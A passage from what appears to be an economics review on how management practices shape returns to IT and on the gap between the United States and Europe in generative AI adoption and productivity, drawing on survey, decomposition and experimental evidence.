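Garicano and Heaton then looked at Compstat, a system that New York's police introduced in 1994. It combines computerised crime maps with regular meetings in which commanders must explain what they are doing about crime in their districts. They counted a department as using such a system if it combined computerised crime analysis, problem-solving methods, feedback on results, deployment by area and more educated officers.

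Police departments with all five elements solved about 2.2 percentage points more of their reported crimes, roughly a tenth above the average of 22 percent. The individual elements had almost no effect on their own, as we would expect if they were complements. This complementarity seems to hold even without a profit motive or a multinational parent.

Garicano and Heaton acknowledge that their evidence is only suggestive. The survey began asking about most of these practices in 1997, and departments answered inconsistently from year to year, so they compare departments with each other rather than tracking each one over time. Better-run departments may both adopt Compstat and solve more crimes. The five elements also don't include performance pay or promotion on merit. The findings support the general idea that IT needs suitable management, but not the specific claim about the four practices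 in the European survey.

### Italy, Spain and Portugal

Schivardi and Schmitz applied the same idea to southern Europe, where productivity growth was especially weak. They measured productivity as output per hour after removing the contribution of non-IT capital. From 1995 to 2015, this measure grew by 0.1 percent a year in both Italy and Spain and 0.5 percent in Portugal, compared with 1.1 percent in Germany.

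Spain's stock of IT capital grew 3.7-fold between 1995 and 2014, nearly as much as Germany's, yet the country's productivity hardly changed. Spanish firms also had the lowest average management score of the four countries.

Across twelve rich countries, management scores had no correlation with productivity growth from 1985 to 1995 but a strong positive one from 1995 to 2008. This fits the theory that management began to matter more when IT became cheap. The sample is small, however, and the scores were all collected after the divergence began.

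Schivardi and Schmitz also partly check the seven-country panel. They matched management scores to software use for 1,361 firms in nine countries, including Spain and the United States, and measured output by value added per worker. The coefficient on the interaction between management and software is 0.091 (standard error 0.055), or 0.067 (0.033) with firm fixed effects. By the first estimate, adding one standard deviation of software raises productivity by 1.9 percent more in a firm whose management score is one standard deviation higher.

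The result is encouraging because it comes from software instead of hardware, but it is not independent, since Schivardi and Schmitz use the same management survey and IT data company as Bloom and colleagues. Schivardi and Schmitz also average all the management questions, and Bloom and colleagues found no significant interaction for that broader score. Both studies therefore find that management matters for IT, but they don't establish which practices matter.

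To estimate the effect on whole economies, Schivardi and Schmitz built a model in which southern countries differ from Germany only in management efficiency. Poor management lowers the gain from adopting IT, so fewer firms adopt it. IT also shifts employment towards larger firms that depend more on formal management, and higher wages in the north attract skilled workers from the south. The table shows their results for 1995 to 2008.

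| Country | Average management score | Productivity gain from IT in the model | Share of the divergence from Germany explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.467 | 11.1% | – |
| Italy | 0.110 | 5.9% | 35% |
| Portugal | −0.124 | 3.4% | 81% |
| Spain | −0.232 | 2.5% | 47% |

These shares depend on the theory being true. The model assumes that management is the only difference between north and south. Schivardi and Schmitz set the overall strength of IT to match outside estimates of its contribution to growth in leading economies.

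The strength of the complementarity is also uncertain. They set it using the ratio of the interaction to the basic return to software, 0.091 to 0.085, and note that Bloom and colleagues' estimates give a similar ratio. Both ratios come from regressions without firm fixed effects. With fixed effects, the basic return is zero in one study and slightly negative in the other, so the ratio no longer makes sense. The percentages suggest that the mechanism could be large enough to matter, but they don't reliably measure its size.

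Pellegrino and Zingales (2017) tested several explanations for Italy's slowdown and, according to Schivardi and Schmitz, concluded that the most likely cause was "familism and cronyism", which left Italian firms unable to benefit from IT. The people-management questions on hiring and promotion are meant to measure something similar.

Pellegrino and Zingales use regressions to compare explanations and favour one main cause, while Schivardi and Schmitz's model leaves about two-thirds of Italy's shortfall against Germany to be explained by other causes. One possible cause is the euro, which other economists argue brought in capital that went to unproductive firms. Another is Italy's labour market reforms, which Daveri and Parisi emphasised in 2010.

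## Whether the same pattern is appearing with AI

Bloom and colleagues wrote in 2012 that American firms might pull ahead of European ones again if another wave of rapid technological change came. Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code in response to prompts, is the obvious test of this forecast. Like computers in 1995, it costs about the same in both places. A ChatGPT Plus subscription is 20 dollars a month in the United States and about 20 euros plus tax in Europe.

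American firms owned more computers per worker than other firms did, and each computer seemed to raise their output by more. With AI, there is much better evidence that American firms use more of it than that they gain more output from using it.

### How many workers and firms use AI

The best comparison comes from Bick and colleagues, who ran the same online survey in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands. They surveyed about 5,000 workers per country in May and June 2025 and about 3,000 in January and February 2026, and weighted the answers to match each country's workforce. They copied their main question, whether people use generative AI for their job, from one that the US government asked about computers between 1984 and 2003. The question misses AI that people use without noticing, such as automatic summaries in a search engine.

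In 2026, 43 percent of American workers used generative AI for their job. The average for the six European countries was 32 percent, with Britain highest at 36 and Italy lowest at 26. Americans who use AI also spend more time using it, so the gap in hours is wider. Americans spent 5.2 percent of all working hours using it, about twice the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy. Between the two rounds, American adoption rose by 3.6 percentage points, while in Germany, France and Italy it rose by at most about one point.

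American use has probably kept growing since then. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, put adoption at work at 45.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, up from 33.3 percent in the third quarter of 2024. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in August 2026, but only 16 percent used it daily. But use at work recently fell in a third survey, by Hartley and others, which is tracked in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

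The figures for firms are harder to compare. In early 2025, 7 percent of American firms and 4 percent of EU firms used AI to produce goods or services, and only Sweden and Austria were ahead of the United States. But most firms with AI use it for other purposes, such as marketing or accounting. When the US Census Bureau widened its question in November 2025 to cover any business function, 17 percent of firms said yes. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) gives about 18 percent for the end of that year. The EU's survey had already found 20 percent in early 2025, so at face value American firms were slightly behind.

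Bick and colleagues think the Census figure is too low. The EU survey lists eight technologies and goes to the person in charge of IT, whereas the Census asks one general question about the previous two weeks. They project that an EU-style survey would have found 34 percent in the United States, based on the European relationship between AI use in production and AI use for any purpose. That is reasonable, but it assumes that American firms divide their AI use between purposes as European firms do.

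*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives and found far higher figures everywhere, probably in part because large firms are overrepresented. It found a fairly modest American lead over Germany in relative terms.

| Measure | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Workers using generative AI for their job, early 2026 | 43% | 32% (six countries) |
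| Share of working hours spent using it, early 2026 | 5.2% | 1.5–2.8% |
| Workers using it outside their job, 2025–26 | 61% | 43–55% |
| Firms using AI in production, early 2025 | 7% | 4% (EU) |
| Firms using AI for any purpose, government surveys in 2025 | 17% | 20% (EU) |
| Firms using AI, executives' reports | 78% | 65% (Germany) |

Raffaella Sadun, a co-author of the 2012 paper, discussed the new study at its launch. In *Discussion of Mind the Gap*, she accepts that there is an American lead but says its size is not yet clear. Her view seems right. The worker surveys deserve the most weight because the same kind of respondent answered the same question in every country.

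### Management and employer encouragement

In the 2026 round, Bick and colleagues also asked workers about rewards, promotion and the handling of poor performers, three of the four people-management topics in the 2006 survey of managers. A worker whose employer scores one standard deviation higher on these practices is 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI. The relationship remains after controls for country, demographics and type of firm. The United States has the highest average score.

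Better-managed firms in Britain were also more likely to use AI. In a government survey from late 2023, 2 percent of firms in the bottom tenth for management used AI, compared with 20 percent in the top tenth. The relationship was similar after controlling for size, age, industry and region. Across eight European countries, management scores and firms' AI adoption have a correlation of 0.81, but the sample is very small and the scores come from factories in 2013 and 2014.

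The transatlantic gap averages 10.9 points over both survey rounds. At 9.6 points per standard deviation, American employers would have to score more than a full standard deviation above European ones to explain all of it. A lead like the one in the 2006 survey, a little over half a standard deviation, would explain about five points of the gap. The two scales differ, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that other factors matter too.

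One candidate is that the United States simply has more of the kinds of workers and firms that use AI everywhere. University graduates are 25 points more likely to use it than other workers, and people up to 45 are 14 points more likely than older ones. Large establishments use it more than small ones. To measure the effect of these differences, Bick and colleagues used an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a standard way of splitting a gap between two groups:

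A_c − A_US = (X_c − X_US)·β_US + X_c·(β_c − β_US)

Here A is the adoption rate, c is a European country, X holds the shares of workers by education, age, sex, occupation, industry and firm size, and β holds the effect of each characteristic on adoption. The first term is the gap that would remain if Europeans with a given set of characteristics behaved just like Americans with the same ones. The second term is everything else. (The April 2026 draft prints X_US in the second term, which leaves the two sides unequal, but the main result depends only on the first.)

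Differences in the mix of workers and firms account for 6.1 points of the 10.9-point average gap, or 55 percent. Occupation, industry and firm size make up two-thirds of that, and demographics make up the rest. The share varies widely by country. These differences explain the whole gap for Sweden but none of it for Britain, because Britain's mix favours AI slightly more than America's does.

Bick and colleagues then added a variable for whether the employer encourages workers to use AI. Together with composition, it explains more than 95 percent of the gap in five of the six countries and 67 percent in Britain. Encouragement alone accounts for 80 percent, which overlaps with the 55 percent for composition, presumably because the industries and large firms that use AI most are also the ones that encourage it.

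These shares vary somewhat between presentations of the study, so composition's share is best given as roughly half. In slides from March 2026, Bick and colleagues put composition at about 50 percent, and composition and encouragement together at about 90 percent. Adam Blandin, one of the team, said on a Brookings podcast that composition explains between a third and a half. The abstract of the May 2026 revision keeps the same conclusions but does not give the shares.

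The result for encouragement is striking, but it explains less about why workers use AI than it might seem to, because an employer who buys AI tools and tells staff to use them has already adopted AI. It leaves open why 48 percent of American workers get such encouragement and only 24 percent of French and Italian workers do.

Causation could also run from use to encouragement. Demirer (2026), in *Discussion of “Mind the Gap”*, describes a bottom-up route in which a worker tries a tool, colleagues copy it, and the manager notices and either approves or restricts it. Personal computers spread partly this way. A magazine reported in 1983 that employees were smuggling them into the office and claiming them as paperweights. If AI spreads the same way, some managers encourage it because their staff already use it. Workers who use AI may also be more likely to remember being encouraged.

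Bick and colleagues report that among workers whose employers provide neither training nor tools, 47 percent of those encouraged to use AI do so, compared with 10 percent of those not encouraged. Providing tools also predicts use, but training does not once they control for encouragement and tools. When the regression includes all three, the management score no longer predicts use. They suggest that well-managed firms raise adoption by promoting AI, and that performance pay does not lead workers to seek it out on their own. The data fit this explanation, but they would also fit one in which a deeper trait of the firm produces both performance-based management and enthusiasm for AI.

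Americans are also 11 to 41 percent more likely than workers in the European countries to use AI outside work, where employers have less influence, compared with 18 to 68 percent more likely to use it at work. People may bring the habit home from work, but Demirer also suggests that people who don't use AI privately are less likely to try it at work.

Regulation is another rival explanation, as it was for retail in the 1990s. Demirer cites his own finding that European firms' use of IT fell by 20 percent relative to American firms' after the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, took effect. He adds that regulation has delayed most AI product features in Europe. He doubts that attitudes explain much, because surveys find low trust in AI in both Europe and the United States.

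Sadun asks whether weak encouragement in Europe is a sensible response to local institutions or a failure of organisation. Advice to managers will change little if firms hold back because labour law makes it expensive to move people between tasks. If the reason is that firms don't know which uses work, she suggests running trials within an industry and making the results visible to every firm.

The British study of IT looked separately at US-owned sites, but Bick and colleagues do not do this for Europe. If people working for American companies in Frankfurt used AI more than people working for other multinationals there, the case that management helps explain differences in AI use would be much stronger.

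### Time saved and productivity

Wider use of AI does not imply a higher return from each use. Bick and colleagues asked users how many more hours they would have needed in the previous week to do the same work without AI. In the United States, 37.1 percent of workers had used it that week and saved 6.1 percent of their hours on average. Across all workers, that comes to

0.371 × 6.1 ≈ 2.3 percent of hours.

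The European average is 1.4 percent, according to the summary of Bick and colleagues' paper. National figures range from 1.0 percent in France to 1.8 percent in Britain.

Most of the difference comes from the number of users. Savings per user vary only from 4.8 to 6.1 percent across the seven countries. Even in the comparison with France, where the overall gap is widest, lower savings per user can account for at most about three-tenths of the gap, measured in logarithms.

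Americans may even save less time than British workers per hour of AI use. They spend 5.2 percent of their hours using AI and save 2.3 percent, or 0.44 hours for each hour of use. British workers spend at most 2.8 percent and save 1.8 percent, or at least 0.64 hours for each hour of use. This comparison is rough because the savings combine both survey rounds while the hours come from 2026 only. The calculation also counts any answer above four hours as five, which understates the savings of heavy users. People presumably start with the tasks where AI helps most, so we would expect heavy users to save less per hour on average. Still, these figures show no American advantage like the higher IT elasticity of US-owned sites in Britain.

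Self-reported time savings are weak evidence about output, since workers may spend the saved time on something other than work. Bick and colleagues therefore also looked at official productivity data for industries. In 29 European countries, industries where AI adoption by firms was 10 percentage points higher had 2.2 to 5.2 points more cumulative productivity growth from 2022 to 2024, after controls for country and industry. In the United States, 10 points more adoption by workers was associated with 2.9 points more growth from late 2022 to late 2025, relative to each industry's earlier trend. In Europe, they found no significant relationship between AI adoption and growth from 2015 to 2019, before the current technology existed, which makes it less likely that the later association reflects earlier differences in growth.

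The estimates look too large to be mostly an effect of AI, though. If another 10 percent of an industry's workers use AI and each saves about 6 percent of their hours, the industry saves 0.6 percent of its hours, a fifth of the American estimate. AI could raise output in ways that users don't count as time saved, but successful industries may also buy more AI. The European adoption figures are from 2025, after the growth they are supposed to explain, and adoption by EU firms stayed at around 8 percent from 2021 to 2023.

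Bick and colleagues say they do not establish causality. The European and American estimates are similar, but this is weak evidence about relative returns because one uses adoption by firms and the other uses adoption by workers.

The size of any AI productivity gap depends heavily on which estimate is used. Scaling the American industry estimate to the 11-point gap in adoption gives the United States 3.2 points of extra growth since 2022, while the estimate based on time savings gives 0.9 points. The smaller figure is more plausible, especially since nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The same executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

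Repeating the 2012 test for AI would require data on output, AI use and management scores for the same firms over several years. Sadun calls for such data. Yotzov and colleagues find that more productive firms use AI more, but that could be because good firms adopt new technology early.

### Poorer countries and the Kenyan experiment

Within Europe, firms in richer countries use AI more. According to Bick and colleagues, more than 35 percent of firms in Denmark, Finland and Sweden used it in 2025, compared with fewer than 10 percent in Greece, Bulgaria, Poland and Romania. They report that the gaps are widening, with the standard deviation across countries rising from 4.9 percentage points in 2021 to 10.0 in 2025. But average adoption in the EU rose faster, from 8 to 20 percent, so the spread narrowed a little relative to the average.

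The pattern extends beyond Europe. In *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, aleximas cites data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in which use per person rises strongly with national income. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary of an executive survey from May to July 2026, American firms reported the highest AI adoption among the seven countries, and Mexican and South African firms reported the lowest. The executives expected these gaps to narrow.

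The most direct evidence of uneven returns comes from Kenya. Otis and colleagues (2024), in *The uneven impact of generative AI on entrepreneurial performance*, gave a randomly chosen group of entrepreneurs a business adviser built on GPT-4. According to Bick and colleagues' summary, revenues rose by 15 percent among strong performers and fell by 10 percent among weak ones. The difference came from which recommendations each group chose to follow, not from the advice itself.

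This result is what we would expect if AI complements business judgement, and random assignment makes it better evidence of cause and effect than any of the cross-country comparisons. It only partly matches the theory about management, because the experiment measured how well people ran a business, while the 2012 paper's argument is about people management. A better model might also give weak performers less harmful advice.

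Most other experiments found the opposite pattern. Customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour, and the less experienced agents gained most. The same was true in nearly all the studies of productivity gains that Bick and colleagues review, which covered tasks such as coding, writing and legal work. The results may differ because a support agent gets help with a well-defined task, while an entrepreneur has to decide which problem to work on and whether a suggestion is good. If so, AI could reduce differences between workers doing the same job and still increase differences between firms.

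### Whether AI needs more reorganisation than earlier IT

Demirer gives a reason to expect AI to depend less on management than earlier technologies did. A steam engine or a mainframe required a large investment, so the firm had to decide to buy one. Anyone with a browser can use a chatbot, and in one survey he cites, 78 percent of AI users brought their own tools to work. A badly managed firm might therefore get some of the benefit even if its managers do nothing.

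Sadun thinks generative AI probably depends on organisation even more than IT did. Firms don't know in advance which tasks it will be good at, and it can do well at one task and badly at a very similar one, so they benefit from letting employees experiment and spreading what they learn. AI also changes whose expertise matters, so firms have to reassign work and authority, and experts who stand to lose may resist. On the Brookings podcast, Blandin made a similar argument from the history of electricity. Electric motors were widely available in the 1880s, but the large productivity gains came only in the 1920s, after factories stopped running every machine off one central shaft and gave each its own motor.

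The two views are compatible if they describe different stages. Individual workers can speed up their existing tasks without much help, but bigger gains may require reorganising work. Gallup's May 2026 figures fit this. In American organisations that had introduced AI, 65 percent of employees said it had improved their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

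If Sadun is right, similar returns per user today are poor evidence that returns will stay similar. She expects productivity to follow a J-curve, falling at first while firms experiment and reorganise, then rising later. Because much of this disruption is fixed and firms cannot spread it out in small steps, she predicts long delays followed by sharp transitions, and larger differences between countries than standard diffusion models imply.

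AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task with little supervision, could strengthen either argument. An agent that completes a whole job might spare a firm from changing how dozens of employees work. But it usually needs access to the firm's systems, which employees cannot grant themselves, so they are less able to adopt agents on their own. The trade-press article *The Transatlantic AI Divide* argues that connecting agents to old company databases takes specialists whom European firms struggle to find. The worker surveys cannot show which argument is right, because they define generative AI as a tool that responds to prompts and do not measure agents separately.
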